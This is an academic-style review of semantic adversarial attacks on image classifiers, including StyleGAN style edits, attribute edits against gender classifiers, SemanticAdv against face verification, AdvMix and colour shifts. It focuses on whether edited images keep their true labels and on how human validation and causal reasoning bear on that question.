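Every successful edit would therefore have changed the true label. Even if the attack's reported success rate were 100%, its validated success rate would be zero, because the classifier would have made no mistakes.

For example, the mug from earlier could come from a generator that also makes bowls and has one latent variable that shrinks the handle. As the attack shrinks the handle, a perfect classifier changes its answer from "mug" to "bowl" only when people would too. The loss then falls as the attacker wanted, because the object has become a bowl.

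An edit can lower the loss against a real classifier either by changing something that affects the classifier's output but doesn't matter to people, such as the texture of a wall, or by changing what makes the object belong to its class. The update rule depends only on the loss, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. As classifiers improve, fewer edits of the first kind will work, but edits of the second kind will always work if the generator can make them.

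With two gender classes, the least likely class for a man's face is "female", so the update changes the styles to raise the classifier's probability that the face is a woman's. If the classifier is good, this is much the same as editing the face to look like a woman's, which face generators can do. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2020) describes changing gender, age, expression, glasses and pose by moving a generator's latent code. *EigenGAN* (2021) presents another layered generator and lists gender and pose among the high-level concepts it can control.

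The argument shows that the gender classifier's changed answer can't be taken as evidence of a mistake. For LSUN, that evidence came from the workers. But the argument doesn't prove that the true label of any particular face changed. The classifier may well have had errors close to every starting face, in which case the attack could have succeeded without making men look like women.

Song and colleagues partly dealt with this problem in the design of their attack. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, a reviewer described a loss that combines two objectives: the image should look like one class to an observer, and the target classifier should assign it to another. A second classifier replaces the observer, since no observer can take part in thousands of small updates. If both classifiers were perfect, they would never disagree, and the attack would correctly find nothing.

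Poursaeed and colleagues' loss has no such second part, and they later argued that making two classifiers disagree lowers the quality of the generated images. The second classifier can also be wrong, so Song and colleagues still needed people to check the results. No public peer review of the StyleGAN attack appears to raise the objection about a perfect classifier.

### Small steps and early stopping

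One reply is that the attack doesn't alter the image enough to change its true class. It moves in small steps and stops at the classifier's first wrong answer, which should come well before a man's face turns into a woman's.

After $n$ steps, no style value has moved by more than $n\epsilon$. For the average style-edited face, that is at most 7.3 × 0.004, or about 0.03. Poursaeed and colleagues say they control only the deviation from the initial latent variables and put no norm limit on the image. In effect, the attack again requires the edited image to stay close to the original, but measures closeness in the generator's inputs rather than in pixels.

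But a limit of 0.03 is little evidence that the label stays the same unless we know how far apart men's and women's faces are on the same scale, and they don't report this. StyleGAN also has thousands of style values, and the attack moves them all in whatever direction lowers the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large effect. Here the effect can also be visible, since the beards disappeared under these same small steps.

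Early stopping has a similar weakness, because it depends on the classifier's prediction and not on a person's judgment. It keeps the attack from going far past the point where the prediction changes. If people's judgments change near that point too, they will disagree about the resulting face. A face that was ambiguous to begin with may need only one or two steps, so a low number of steps doesn't show that its original label is still correct.

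On LSUN the edits preserved the labels, but the small steps and a generator limited to one kind of scene could both have helped. To separate these effects, researchers could save each face after every step and ask people to label the whole series. If nearly everyone still gave the original label to the image on which the classifier first failed, the reply would hold for faces too.

### From attack to training method

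In their 2019 work, Poursaeed and colleagues also trained the LSUN scene classifier on edited images, combining 400,000 clean images with 50,000 noise edits and 50,000 style edits. Its accuracy on edited test images rose from 0% to 81.2% for noise and 76.9% for style, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.7% to 87.6%. The original classifier scored 0% because the attack continues until that classifier is wrong. Poursaeed and colleagues don't say whether they tested the new classifier with a fresh attack, which would be a harder test, or with images that had fooled the old one.

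In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) make training the main subject and present the same edits as a way to improve a model. They trained on equal numbers of clean and edited images, and edited small groups of neighbouring layers separately for more variety. They kept only edits that fooled the classifier within 10 steps. Clean accuracy now improved slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN and from 95.7% to 96.2% on the gender task. Training on pixel attacks with a similar step limit lowered clean accuracy on both.

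The new classifier was also more robust to kinds of attack not used in its training. The table compares its accuracy on LSUN with that of classifiers trained by two other methods.

| Trained on | Clean images | Pixel attack | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN edits | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Pixel attacks | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
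| Perceptual attacks | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

A perceptual attack limits how much an image can change, using a neural network's estimate of visual difference. The model trained on StyleGAN edits did best on recolouring and spatial distortion, neither of which was in its training data, but the model trained on pixel attacks resisted pixel attacks much better. These results support using a mix of coarse and fine edits, at least for scenes.

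AdvMix, another training method that uses StyleGAN, avoids coarse edits because they might change the label. In the 2021 paper, Poursaeed and colleagues reply that this is "not true", since coarse changes of style do not alter the label, and they give gender as their example. Yet the paper's label vote is the same LSUN vote as before, with the same percentages. Their earlier remarks about masculine faces and missing beards count against such a general claim, as does the fact that other face generators can be used to change gender deliberately.

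They add that limiting the number of steps lets them use both coarse and fine edits. But they say they set the limit to avoid unrealistic images, and a realistic face can still have the wrong label. Style edits on faces took 7.3 steps on average, so many edits like those in the 2019 work would fall within a limit of 10.

The improved accuracy on the gender task is indirect evidence in their favour. Each edited face keeps its original label during training, so if most of the edited men had come to look like women, the classifier would have learned from many wrong labels and its accuracy on ordinary faces should have suffered. But a smaller number of errors could easily go unnoticed. If 20% of the edited faces had changed class, only 10% of all the training labels would be wrong, because half the images were clean, and the benefit of more varied pictures might outweigh the harm from those errors.

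*Ensembling With Deep Generative Views* (2021) gives some reason to expect such a benefit. It used StyleGAN2, the next version of the generator, to change features such as pose, shape and colour in pictures of faces, cats and cars. Training on the generated pictures improved the classifiers, particularly for cars and cats. A gain in accuracy can show that edited pictures are useful on average, but finding out how many of the edited faces kept their labels requires asking people.

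## Face edits against gender classifiers and identity checks

The StyleGAN attack sometimes removed a man's beard. This edit doesn't change who he is or whether he is smiling, but it may change whether people take him for a man. Whether it keeps the true label therefore depends on the task.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked a gender classifier by changing features such as glasses and apparent age. The paper's supplement describes the same attack on an age classifier, with apparent gender among the features it could change. An edit to apparent age or apparent gender would preserve the correct label in one task but change it in the other.

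### Seven edits and three tasks

The table applies some common edits to three tasks. It assumes that the program makes the named edit and changes nothing else.

| Edit | Gender: man or woman? | Identity: same person as in another photo? | Smiling or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses added | Same label | Same label | Same label |
| Hair recoloured | Same label | Same label | Same label |
| Beard removed | **Disputed** | Same label | Same label |
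| Make-up added | **Disputed** | **Disputed** if heavy | Same label |
| Age changed | Same label for adults | **Disputed** | Same label |
| Apparent gender changed | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | Same label |
| Smile added | Same label | Same label | New label |

Some cells in the gender column are disputed because, as with the StyleGAN faces, the label could describe either the person or how the face looks. These edits can change the label only if it describes how the face looks.

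It is harder to judge whether an edit preserves identity when it changes the person's age. Real photographs of a woman at 25 and at 70 show the same person, but an edited photograph shows only a program's prediction of how she will look, which may resemble a relative more than her.

### Optimising glasses, age and nose shape

Joshi and colleagues used two programs that can change one feature of an existing photograph, a Fader Network and AttGAN. In a Fader Network, an encoder turns the photograph into a compact code, and a decoder redraws the face from that code and a separate list of attribute values. During training, another network learns to predict the attributes from the code, and the encoder learns to remove the information that makes this possible. Whether the decoder draws glasses then depends on the list, so changing the value for glasses adds or removes them. AttGAN uses a classifier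 during training to check that the redrawn face has the requested attributes.

If $G(x, a)$ is the face redrawn from photograph $x$ with attribute list $a$, the attack looks for a list such that

$$f(G(x, a)) \neq f(x),$$

where $f$ is the gender classifier. It works out how each attribute value affects the classifier's scores for the two genders, and adjusts the values until the answer changes.

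The attacks used 500 test photographs from CelebA, the celebrity face dataset that also supplied the training data. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after some of the attacks.

| Editing program | Attributes the attack could change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Glasses | 52% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14% |
| Fader Network | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% |
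| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% |
| AttGAN | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% |

Accuracy on unedited photographs was 99.7% according to the paper and 95.6% according to its supplement. Redrawing the photographs alone reduced accuracy only slightly. When Joshi and colleagues tried ten random settings of a single attribute and kept the worst, accuracy stayed between 89% and 96%.

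The result for glasses is the most persuasive, because hardly anyone thinks that glasses change a person's gender. People do use moustaches to judge gender, and they may also use eyebrows and nose shape. Adding eyebrows to the AttGAN attack lowered accuracy by 31 points, but some of those faces may really have looked like the other gender.

Nobody checked whether the edited faces still fit their labels. Each one kept the label that CelebA gave the original photograph, on the assumption that the program had changed only the chosen attributes. Joshi and colleagues write that such pictures would seem natural to a human observer, but they report no test with observers. They also say that attributes "cannot be perfectly decoupled". If most of the people with glasses in the training photographs were men, for example, adding glasses might also make the jaw heavier. The success rate for glasses,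 counting only faces that still fit their labels, is therefore at most 48% and could be a good deal lower.

Their comparison with pixel attacks doesn't settle the question either. The largest change to a pixel value in the multi-attribute edits was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range. They gave the pixel attacks the same limit, which is enough to replace almost any face with almost any other. One of those attacks reduced accuracy to zero, but with a limit that large, someone would need to check separately whether its images still matched their labels.

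### Making one person pass for another

An identity check compares two photographs. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system accepts the pair as one person if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances, in which the system accepts two different people as one. For one of the networks that Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked in *SemanticAdv*, a threshold of 1.24 gave one false acceptance in 1,000, and 0.60 gave one in 10,000.

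Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of Anna to pass as Beth. The attack first uses an editing program called StarGAN to make a version of Anna with, say, blond hair. It could then try every shade between her own colour and blond, but this kind of blending succeeded at most 0.31% of the time, even at the looser threshold. Qiu and colleagues instead blended the two pictures inside the editing program, at a stage where it represents a face as a grid of features:

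$$f^* = \beta \odot f_{\text{original}} + (1 - \beta) \odot f_{\text{edited}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{original}}$ and $f_{\text{edited}}$ are the features of the two pictures of Anna. The $\odot$ means that each feature has its own mixing weight in $\beta$, between 0 and 1, so one feature might come entirely from the original and the next mostly from the blond version. The attack adjusts the weights until the decoded face falls within the threshold distance of Beth. A second term in the loss penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring weights.

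They tried 17 edits on photographs of 1,280 people. At the looser threshold, the average success rate was about 99% or higher on all four networks. At the stricter one, it was between 77% and 96%, and at least one edit worked for every person. The attack also transferred to commercial services that the researchers had not used to make the images. At a threshold that allows one false acceptance in 1,000, it fooled Face++ 67.7% of the time and AliYun 36.5%.

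The visible edits alone almost never fooled the networks. When Qiu and colleagues submitted the edited pictures without the optimised mixing, even the best of the 17 edits succeeded for no more than 0.31% of people, and for none at the stricter thresholds. A less obvious pattern fooled the networks, and the visible change, such as a new hair colour, gave the attacker somewhere to hide it. A system that accepts Anna as Beth has failed either way, but SemanticAdv is weaker evidence about large visible changes than it seems from its pictures.

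The researchers used their own judgement to choose 17 attributes they considered "identity-preserving", mostly to do with expression and hair colour. They also ran a study in which 77 people made 2,620 judgements. Each time, a participant saw an original and an attacked picture for two seconds and chose the more reasonable-looking one. For attacks made at the strictest threshold, people chose the attacked picture 39% of the time, compared with 30% for a pixel attack. The researchers did not ask participants whether the attacked picture still looked like the same person.

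Every feature in the blend lies between the features of two pictures of Anna, so the blend is unlikely to look strongly like Beth. It still could, because the attack chooses the blend that a face-recognition network scores as most similar to Beth. To check, researchers could show people the attacked picture with another photograph of each woman and ask which woman the attacked picture shows.

Identity also involves a fact outside the picture, which is who stood in front of the camera. If an edit made a photograph of Anna look exactly like Beth, every judge could say "Beth" and be wrong about who was photographed.

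### A face with no original

Song and colleagues ran the same kind of search for faces as for digits, asking their generator for a woman or a man that the target classifier would assign to the other gender. The search minimised a sum of three terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong gender. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the latent variables near a random starting point, so that the attack doesn't keep producing one face. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as a second classifier becomes more confident in the requested gender. For faces, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were both 100. For the MNIST digits, $\lambda_2$ was 0, so the second classifier played no part in the search.

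Song and colleagues attacked a gender classifier they had trained to resist pixel attacks. It was right on 97.3% of ordinary photographs, and a standard pixel attack succeeded only 20.5% of the time. They generated 100 faces for each requested gender, and a majority of five workers saw that gender in 91.1% of the faces. Their procedure restarted from a new random point whenever a search failed, so the 91.1% covers only finished faces and leaves out abandoned searches.

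This is the best check on labels in any of the three attacks, but all five workers agreed on only about 55% of the CelebA faces. If the faces were equally clear and the workers answered independently, that would mean each worker gave the majority answer about 89% of the time.

Gender is much clearer in real photographs. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators separately label 1,000 CelebA photographs, and the two disagreed about gender on 23. At that rate, five independent annotators would all agree on at least 94% of the photographs. Part of the gap may come from less careful crowd workers or from a generator that drew poor faces even before the attack. Song and colleagues tested their workers on real digits, and the majority was right 99.6% of the time, but they report no such test on real faces or unattacked generated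 faces. The majority vote still supports most of the labels, but without those tests we can't tell how much the search made the faces more ambiguous.

They also give a theoretical reason to think the classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the generator. A generator turns a few latent variables into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. In a simplified model with random, independent weights, a small change to a few inputs changes each output only slightly, but small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in an output. A small change to the latent variables should therefore barely alter the picture but could still change the classifier's answer.

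However, that argument concerns the average change per pixel, and a label can depend on a small part of the picture, such as a moustache. A trained generator can also change the pixels in that part together, which a model with independent random weights doesn't represent.

### What a gender label in CelebA records

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. Each photograph has 40 true-or-false attributes, one of which is "Male". A professional labelling company supplied the attributes, so as far as anyone has documented, the "Male" label records an annotator's judgement of the photograph rather than what the person in it would have said.

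Annotators judge gender very consistently. In the test by Wu and colleagues, there were 23 disagreements about gender, compared with 3 about glasses, 34 about whether a beard was absent, 141 about smiling, 169 about whether the person was young and 181 about heavy make-up. The annotators agreed on whether a face was oval little more often than chance. By this measure, labels for smiling are less reliable than labels for gender, even though the table of edits shows fewer disputes for smiling. People may disagree about whether a face is smiling and still agree that glasses don't change the answer.

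CelebA's own labels show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images in the dataset. The gender labels contradicted each other in 12 pairs, the fewest for any of the 40 attributes. *MAAD-Face* (2020), a separate check of CelebA, found that the labels for 14 of the 40 attributes were more than 90% correct.

The labels still contain errors, mostly among those marked "male". When two people from Wu's group reviewed samples and agreed on corrections, they rejected 4.2% of the "male" labels but only 0.18% of the others. If about 44% of CelebA's photographs are labelled male, as in the duplicate pairs, then roughly 2% of all its gender labels are wrong by the reviewers' standard. A classifier that matches 99.7% of the labels, the higher figure for the one Joshi and colleagues attacked, must repeat most of those mistakes. By the reviewers' standard, it would be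 wrong on some clean photographs where its answer is counted as correct, and some of its apparent errors after an edit might be right.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two strangers who rely on the same hair, jaw and make-up can agree about a photograph and both be wrong about the person.

Liu and Guo (2018) argue in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* that attributes such as gender and nose size should stay the same across a person's photographs, so a difference in these labels between two pictures is a mistake to correct. They labelled two other datasets on this principle. Three volunteers saw several pictures of each person together, and a majority vote decided one set of labels for all of them. When Liu and Guo ran their own attribute classifier on CelebA's test photographs, its gender predictions sometimes differed between pictures of the same person. The inconsistency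 score was 6.95 on a scale from 0 to 100, which means that on average about 3.5% of a person's pictures received the less common prediction.

By that principle, a classifier that outputs "female" for any edited photograph of a real man is wrong, even if the face now looks like a woman's to everyone who sees it. The attack would count as a success because the output matched how the picture looks. That makes sense if the system is meant to recover a fact about the man, but a classifier trained on CelebA learns to reproduce annotators' impressions of single images.

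This principle gives no answer for a synthetic face, because there is no real person to ask about their gender or to find in another photograph. Song and colleagues told their generator to make a woman, but it had learned that category from CelebA's labels, which came from annotators' impressions. The many StyleGAN faces generated from random numbers also have no real person behind them. A classifier can be wrong about such a face only in the sense that people see it differently.

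### Whether a majority vote is enough

Some would say that this sense is all the task requires. If a gender classifier's job is to report how a face looks to people, then the majority's impression is the correct answer, and no further fact is needed. Song and colleagues, whose definition rests on human judgement, chose digits and gender partly because they expected workers to find these labels easy and unambiguous. A generated 3 has no writer who meant to write a 3, but people readily call it one and say a classifier is wrong to read it as an 8. A reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues also saw no inherent reason why an adversarial example should come from an existing sample.

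I find no good objection to this for a synthetic face that nearly everyone sees the same way.

 If 98 people in 100 see a woman and the classifier answers "male", it has failed at the task its training labels defined.

The standard doesn't carry over to claims about real people. A company that uses the classifier to record its customers' gender needs each customer's actual gender, which a vote among strangers can get wrong. An attack validated by such a vote shows that the classifier's output differs from how most people perceive the face. But to measure how often the classifier misgenders people, researchers would have to compare its output with what those people say about themselves.

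A majority can also depend on what researchers show annotators and which answers they offer. Wu's annotators saw only cropped faces, and a wider picture with more hair and clothing might have changed some answers. Wu and colleagues added a third value, "information not visible", to the open-mouth labels for photographs in which something hid the mouth. Song's workers could reject a face as belonging to no class, but a worker who finds a face androgynous may still feel obliged to pick a class.

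A three-to-two vote is weak grounds for calling a classifier wrong, because replacing one worker could reverse it. For edited photographs, it would help to ask people to label the image both before and after the edit. Suppose 95% of people see a man in the original, and the classifier labels the edited version "female". If 90% still see a man after the edit, the classifier is wrong. If the share falls to 55%, the edit has made the face ambiguous, and neither answer is clearly wrong. If it falls to 10%, the edit has changed the gender most people perceive, and by that standard "female" is correct.

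## Deciding in advance which attributes do not affect the label

A researcher could avoid asking people to check every edited face by deciding, before the attack starts, to let it change only attributes that can't affect the label in the task at hand. If the researcher chooses these attributes correctly, every edited image keeps its original label.

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvMix, a training method that relies on deciding in advance which attributes do not affect the label. Poursaeed and colleagues criticised the method for avoiding coarse edits.

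### Two groups of latent variables

Gowal and colleagues divide a generator's latent variables into a label-dependent group, $z_\parallel$, and a label-independent group, $z_\perp$. The generator $g$ combines them into a picture $x = g(z_\parallel, z_\perp)$ with true label $y$. The division is valid if

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel).$$

This is a conditional-independence test. Once we know the label-dependent variables, learning the others must not change the probability of any label. For a handwritten digit, $z_\parallel$ might describe the shape of the strokes and $z_\perp$ their colour. If we already know that the strokes form a 3, we learn nothing more about which digit it is from seeing that they are green.

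AdvMix then looks for the label-independent values on which the classifier $F$ does worst:

$$z_\perp^* = \arg\max_{\tilde z_\perp} \; J\big(F(g(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big).$$

The loss $J$ rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label $y$. The search keeps $z_\parallel$ fixed. Training then adjusts the classifier to do better on the image the search found, which keeps the label $y$.

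If the condition holds, this design answers the objection about a perfect classifier. Such a classifier would give the right label for every value of $z_\perp$, so the search would find no errors. But AdvMix has this advantage only if the variables are divided correctly.

### Mixing two faces

In this example, the task is to say whether a face is smiling. Face A is an unsmiling woman in dim light, and face B is a man with pink cheeks, lit by a camera flash.

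The program first finds latent variables with which StyleGAN reproduces A. It keeps A's styles for the early layers and takes the rest from B. StyleGAN then draws the mixed picture:

$$\tilde{x} = g(z_\parallel^A, z_\perp^B), \qquad \tilde{y} = y^A.$$

The new face should have A's features and closed mouth, with B's colouring and lighting. It keeps A's label, "not smiling".

In practice the program usually generates B's values at random instead of taking them from a photograph. It then adjusts them in small steps to raise the classifier's loss, keeping each within 0.03 of its starting value. During training it tries five random starting points for each picture. The 0.03 limit is measured from B's starting values, not from A's, so the mixed picture can look very different from A in colour and lighting.

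### Fine styles as the safe ones

StyleGAN doesn't separate the variables that affect a label from those that don't, so Gowal and colleagues assume that fine styles are label-independent. They leave coarse styles, such as pose, unchanged because these might affect the label. For faces, they define fine styles as those at resolutions from 128×128 upwards, although the code in their supplement replaces layers from 64×64 upwards. They add that other changes are possible if one is certain they don't affect the label.

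The assumption about coarse styles is stricter than necessary for the smiling task. A smiling person who turns their head is still smiling, so pose can change without changing the label as long as the mouth stays visible. AdvMix does not vary pose, so it misses any errors that an unusual pose would cause.

The assumption that fine styles do not affect the label fails for some other tasks. Gowal and colleagues' method produces variations such as added make-up and changed skin tone. CelebA has labels for heavy make-up and pale skin, so an edit to the fine styles could change either label.

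Hair colour is a clearer case. In one task described in *DDB* (2025), a classifier sorts CelebA's celebrities into blond and not blond, so hair colour determines the label. Gender and hair length only correlate with it, because most of the blond people in the dataset are women with long hair. Using AdvMix's default division here could give a blond woman another person's black hair and train the classifier to call her blond. Hair length, which StyleGAN's coarse layers largely control, could change without affecting the label.

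Gowal and colleagues tested four CelebA attributes but named only smiling. They withheld the other three names because of their "sensitive connotation", so readers can't judge whether fine styles affect those labels. On the hardest of the three, the search reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 78.05% to 0.23%. The classifier may have been very fragile, or the new colours may often have changed the correct answer. AdvMix training raised accuracy on unedited photographs for this attribute to 79.47%, which suggests that most of the training labels were still right, though a smaller share may have been wrong.

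### When colour predicts the digit

Gowal and colleagues made a dataset called Color-MNIST to study an attribute that predicts the label without determining it. In the training images, each digit has its own average colour, and the researchers control how much individual examples vary around it. The test images have random colours, so a classifier that relies on colour can do well in training and badly on the test.

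Suppose each digit always has the same colour, say green for every 3 and red for every 7. Once we know either the shape or the colour, the other adds no information about the label, so the conditional-independence test accepts either one as the label-dependent part. A researcher who chose colour would redraw a green 3 as a green 7, keep the label "3", and end up training a colour detector.

Nobody can detect this mistake from the training images, because they include no green 7s. Somebody has to specify that the task is to read digits, as Gowal and colleagues did when they gave the test digits random colours.

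More varied data would help, but only up to a point. If a few 7s are green, colour sometimes predicts the wrong digit while shape still predicts the right one, so shape is the better predictor. But some digits are written so badly that they could be a 3 or a 7, and a green one is more likely to be a 3. Colour then adds information even when we know the shape, so it fails the test as a label-independent attribute, although painting the badly written digit red would not turn it into a 7.

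The test can therefore accept attributes that affect the label and reject attributes that don't, because it measures whether an attribute helps to predict the label rather than whether changing the attribute would change the label.

Once a person has decided that colour doesn't matter, AdvMix can use that decision to improve a classifier. In one experiment the digits were only red, green or blue, and 99.9% of those used to train the generator were red. A simple classifier trained with randomly chosen colours scored 53.56% on the test, while one trained with AdvMix scored 85.00%. Random choice seldom produced green or blue digits, but AdvMix searched for them because the classifier got them wrong. When the generator was trained on all three colours in equal proportion, random choice did slightly better, with 88.55% against 85.07%.

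### The smile detector

On ordinary CelebA test photographs, AdvMix raised the accuracy of a smile classifier from 90.22% to 92.29%, removing about a fifth of its errors. Training with random fine styles gave 90.36%. Gowal and colleagues also searched for harmful fine styles for each test photograph. Under this attack, the ordinary classifier was right 18.60% of the time and the AdvMix classifier 74.55%.

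The pictures in Gowal and colleagues' supplement suggest why the ordinary classifier failed. It classified five generated faces as not smiling, and the search changed its prediction for four of them. Brighter skin and rosier cheeks tended to change the prediction to "smiling". Gowal and colleagues think the brighter faces look like flash photographs, in which people more often smile. If so, the flash is like the green of the 3s, because it helps to predict a smile but doesn't cause one.

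They report no human labels for the edited faces. Since fine styles mainly affect colour and texture, the edits probably preserved most smiles. But people often disagree about smiles even in unedited CelebA photographs, and new shading around the mouth could easily change how they judge a slight one. The attack's true success rate may therefore be somewhat lower than these figures.

Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable set of latent variables is "rarely possible", because people don't always know which attributes should affect the label. Even when they do, they need latent variables that control those attributes separately.

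### Training a network to separate the variables

Some later attacks try to learn this separation through training. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) train an encoder to turn each digit image into 20 numbers and a second network to predict the digit from those numbers. They also train the encoder to make these predictions fail. The numbers should then describe only features that all digits share, such as stroke thickness or slant. The attack changes the numbers one at a time.

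This requirement is weaker than the one in AdvMix. It asks only that the label-independent variables reveal nothing about the label by themselves:

$$P(y \mid z_\perp) = P(y).$$

If half the examples of every digit in a dataset are upside down, knowing that a picture is upside down gives no clue to its label, so orientation would meet this requirement. But AdvMix's condition, applied to the labels people give, would exclude orientation, because turning a 6 upside down makes people read it as a 9.

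One of the 20 numbers controls how far the horizontal stroke of a 7 bends, and changing it made a classifier with 99.1% accuracy misread the digit as a 1. Wang and colleagues write that the altered digit should look like natural handwriting and "fool both a classifier and human". They may only mean that people won't notice the editing. But if people also read the digit as a 1, its true label has changed and the classifier is correct.

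Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, use the labels more directly. Their generator takes a set of numbers specifying the digit, two numbers left free to describe its appearance, and random noise. During training, another network has to recover the intended digit from each image. The attack then fixes the digit and changes only the two appearance numbers. Li and colleagues say this gives their images "legitimate semantics" and report a success rate of 88.61% on MNIST.

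In one example, the attack opens a gap at the lower left of a 0 and gradually widens it until the classifier labels the image a 7. The digit setting is still 0, but people recognise a 0 largely by its closed loop. If the gap is wide enough, they might call the image a 7 or not see a digit at all. Li and colleagues report no human labels, so their claim that the images are legitimate depends on the network that checked them during training.

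Labels can also determine which attributes count as style. *CLEAR* (2025) describes a way to separate content from style using only labels for the content, without a list of styles. Whoever chose the labels has still decided in advance what counts as content. For example, colour can count as style if the labels are digits, and the digit's shape can if the labels are colours.

Even then, a variable may control more than one attribute. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) compares several methods and finds that the standard ones mix lighting and background into the variables meant to describe an object. Its own method learns 12 variables for six known factors so that the extra ones can represent the background. The style-transfer technique used in *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) learns to change an image's appearance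 while keeping as much of its structure as possible, without assuming that the two can be perfectly separated. This reduces the risk of changing the content but doesn't eliminate it.

### What would change the label

The scrawled green digit shows why some researchers define relevant attributes by cause. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a correlation between two things is causal if changing one also changes the other. The tide correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not brighten the sky. Likewise, hair colour is relevant to the label "blond" and hair length is not, because dyeing the hair changes the label but cutting it doesn't.

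This definition suits label-preserving changes better than a test of whether an attribute predicts the label. Measured correlation can be a poor guide to relevance, as *FiLoRA* (2026) illustrates. A model used several of the 20 feature groups most strongly associated with the labels mainly as spurious cues. In RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional expressions, surface visual features gave a model about as much information about the label as the expressions did.

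Collecting more data doesn't always help either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear near water more often, so even a representative set of photographs would link the background to the label. The survey calls features relevant if they help to solve the task "in the intended way", so someone has to specify what that way is.

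On a causal account, an adversarial change exploits an attribute that affects the classifier's answer but not the true label. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes pixel attacks in these terms, because the added noise has no causal connection with the object's category and is associated with a category only through the model. The same description fits a camera flash that causes a classifier to detect a smile. Hardly anyone would dispute that noise too faint to see leaves the category unchanged, but the same claim about a visible change needs a separate argument.

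Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, apply a causal account to a classifier that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. In their causal diagram, sex, age, race, lung size and the presence of fluid all affect the image. They choose age and sex as attributes that should not affect the diagnosis. A generator then makes 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, and they average the classifier's predictions over these versions.

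To test the method, they removed about 95% of the men with fluid and the women without it from the training data, so that being female predicted the disease. The classifier's average loss on the original X-rays from a balanced test set hardly changed, going from 0.444 to 0.443, but the loss for predictions averaged over the 16 versions rose from 0.501 to 0.614. The classifier's dependence on sex was therefore detectable with the generated images but not with the ordinary test.

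That result relies on the diagram and on the generator. If the generator removed some of the fluid while making a patient look younger, the classifier's answer should change. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their measures depend on the generator's causal validity, and recommend checking it separately. The choice of attributes also depends on the purpose of the test. Age has no bearing on whether an X-ray shows fluid, but it could help estimate how likely a patient is to become ill, and a classifier built for that purpose could reasonably use it.

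### Limiting the distance instead

*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does not use a list of permitted attributes. It attacks face recognition by moving the latent variables of StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, in whatever direction most reduces the similarity the system measures between two pictures of the same person. The main directions turned out to involve ageing, pose and lighting. To keep the person recognisable, the method limits how far the variables can move in total.

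On a standard set of face photographs, one recognition system correctly matched 99.1% of unedited pairs, but only 93.5% under an attack with a limit of 1.0 and 39.5% with a limit of 3.0. Shapira and colleagues report that at 3.0 people also became substantially worse at telling whether two pictures showed the same person, and they describe that setting as a stress test, not a realistic threat. Some of the system's apparent errors at 3.0 may therefore involve faces that people would no longer match either.

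## Changing colour and texture

Whether a new colour or texture keeps the true label depends on the classes in the task. A 3 is still a 3 in any colour, and the Color-MNIST experiments relied on this. But a picture of a black swan recoloured white no longer fits ImageNet's "black swan" class.

### One colour shift for the whole picture

The recolouring attack by Hosseini and Poovendran describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1, running from red through green and blue back to red. Saturation is the strength of the colour, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue readings. The attack picks one hue shift $\delta_H$ and one saturation shift $\delta_S$ and applies them to every pixel:

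$$x^*_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x^*_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x^*_V = x_V.$$

The "mod 1" wraps the hue around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. A hue shift of one third turns a red pixel with RGB readings of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 into a green one with readings of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Two readings have changed by 0.6, far more than a small pixel-norm limit allows, but the HSV value is still 0.8. Applying the same shift to every pixel keeps the picture smooth, whereas shifting each pixel at random would leave visible noise.

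The attack tries up to 1,000 random shifts in hue and saturation per picture and stops when the classifier's answer changes. The hue can shift by any amount from the first try. The saturation shift starts at zero, and its range widens with each try because large saturation changes look less natural.

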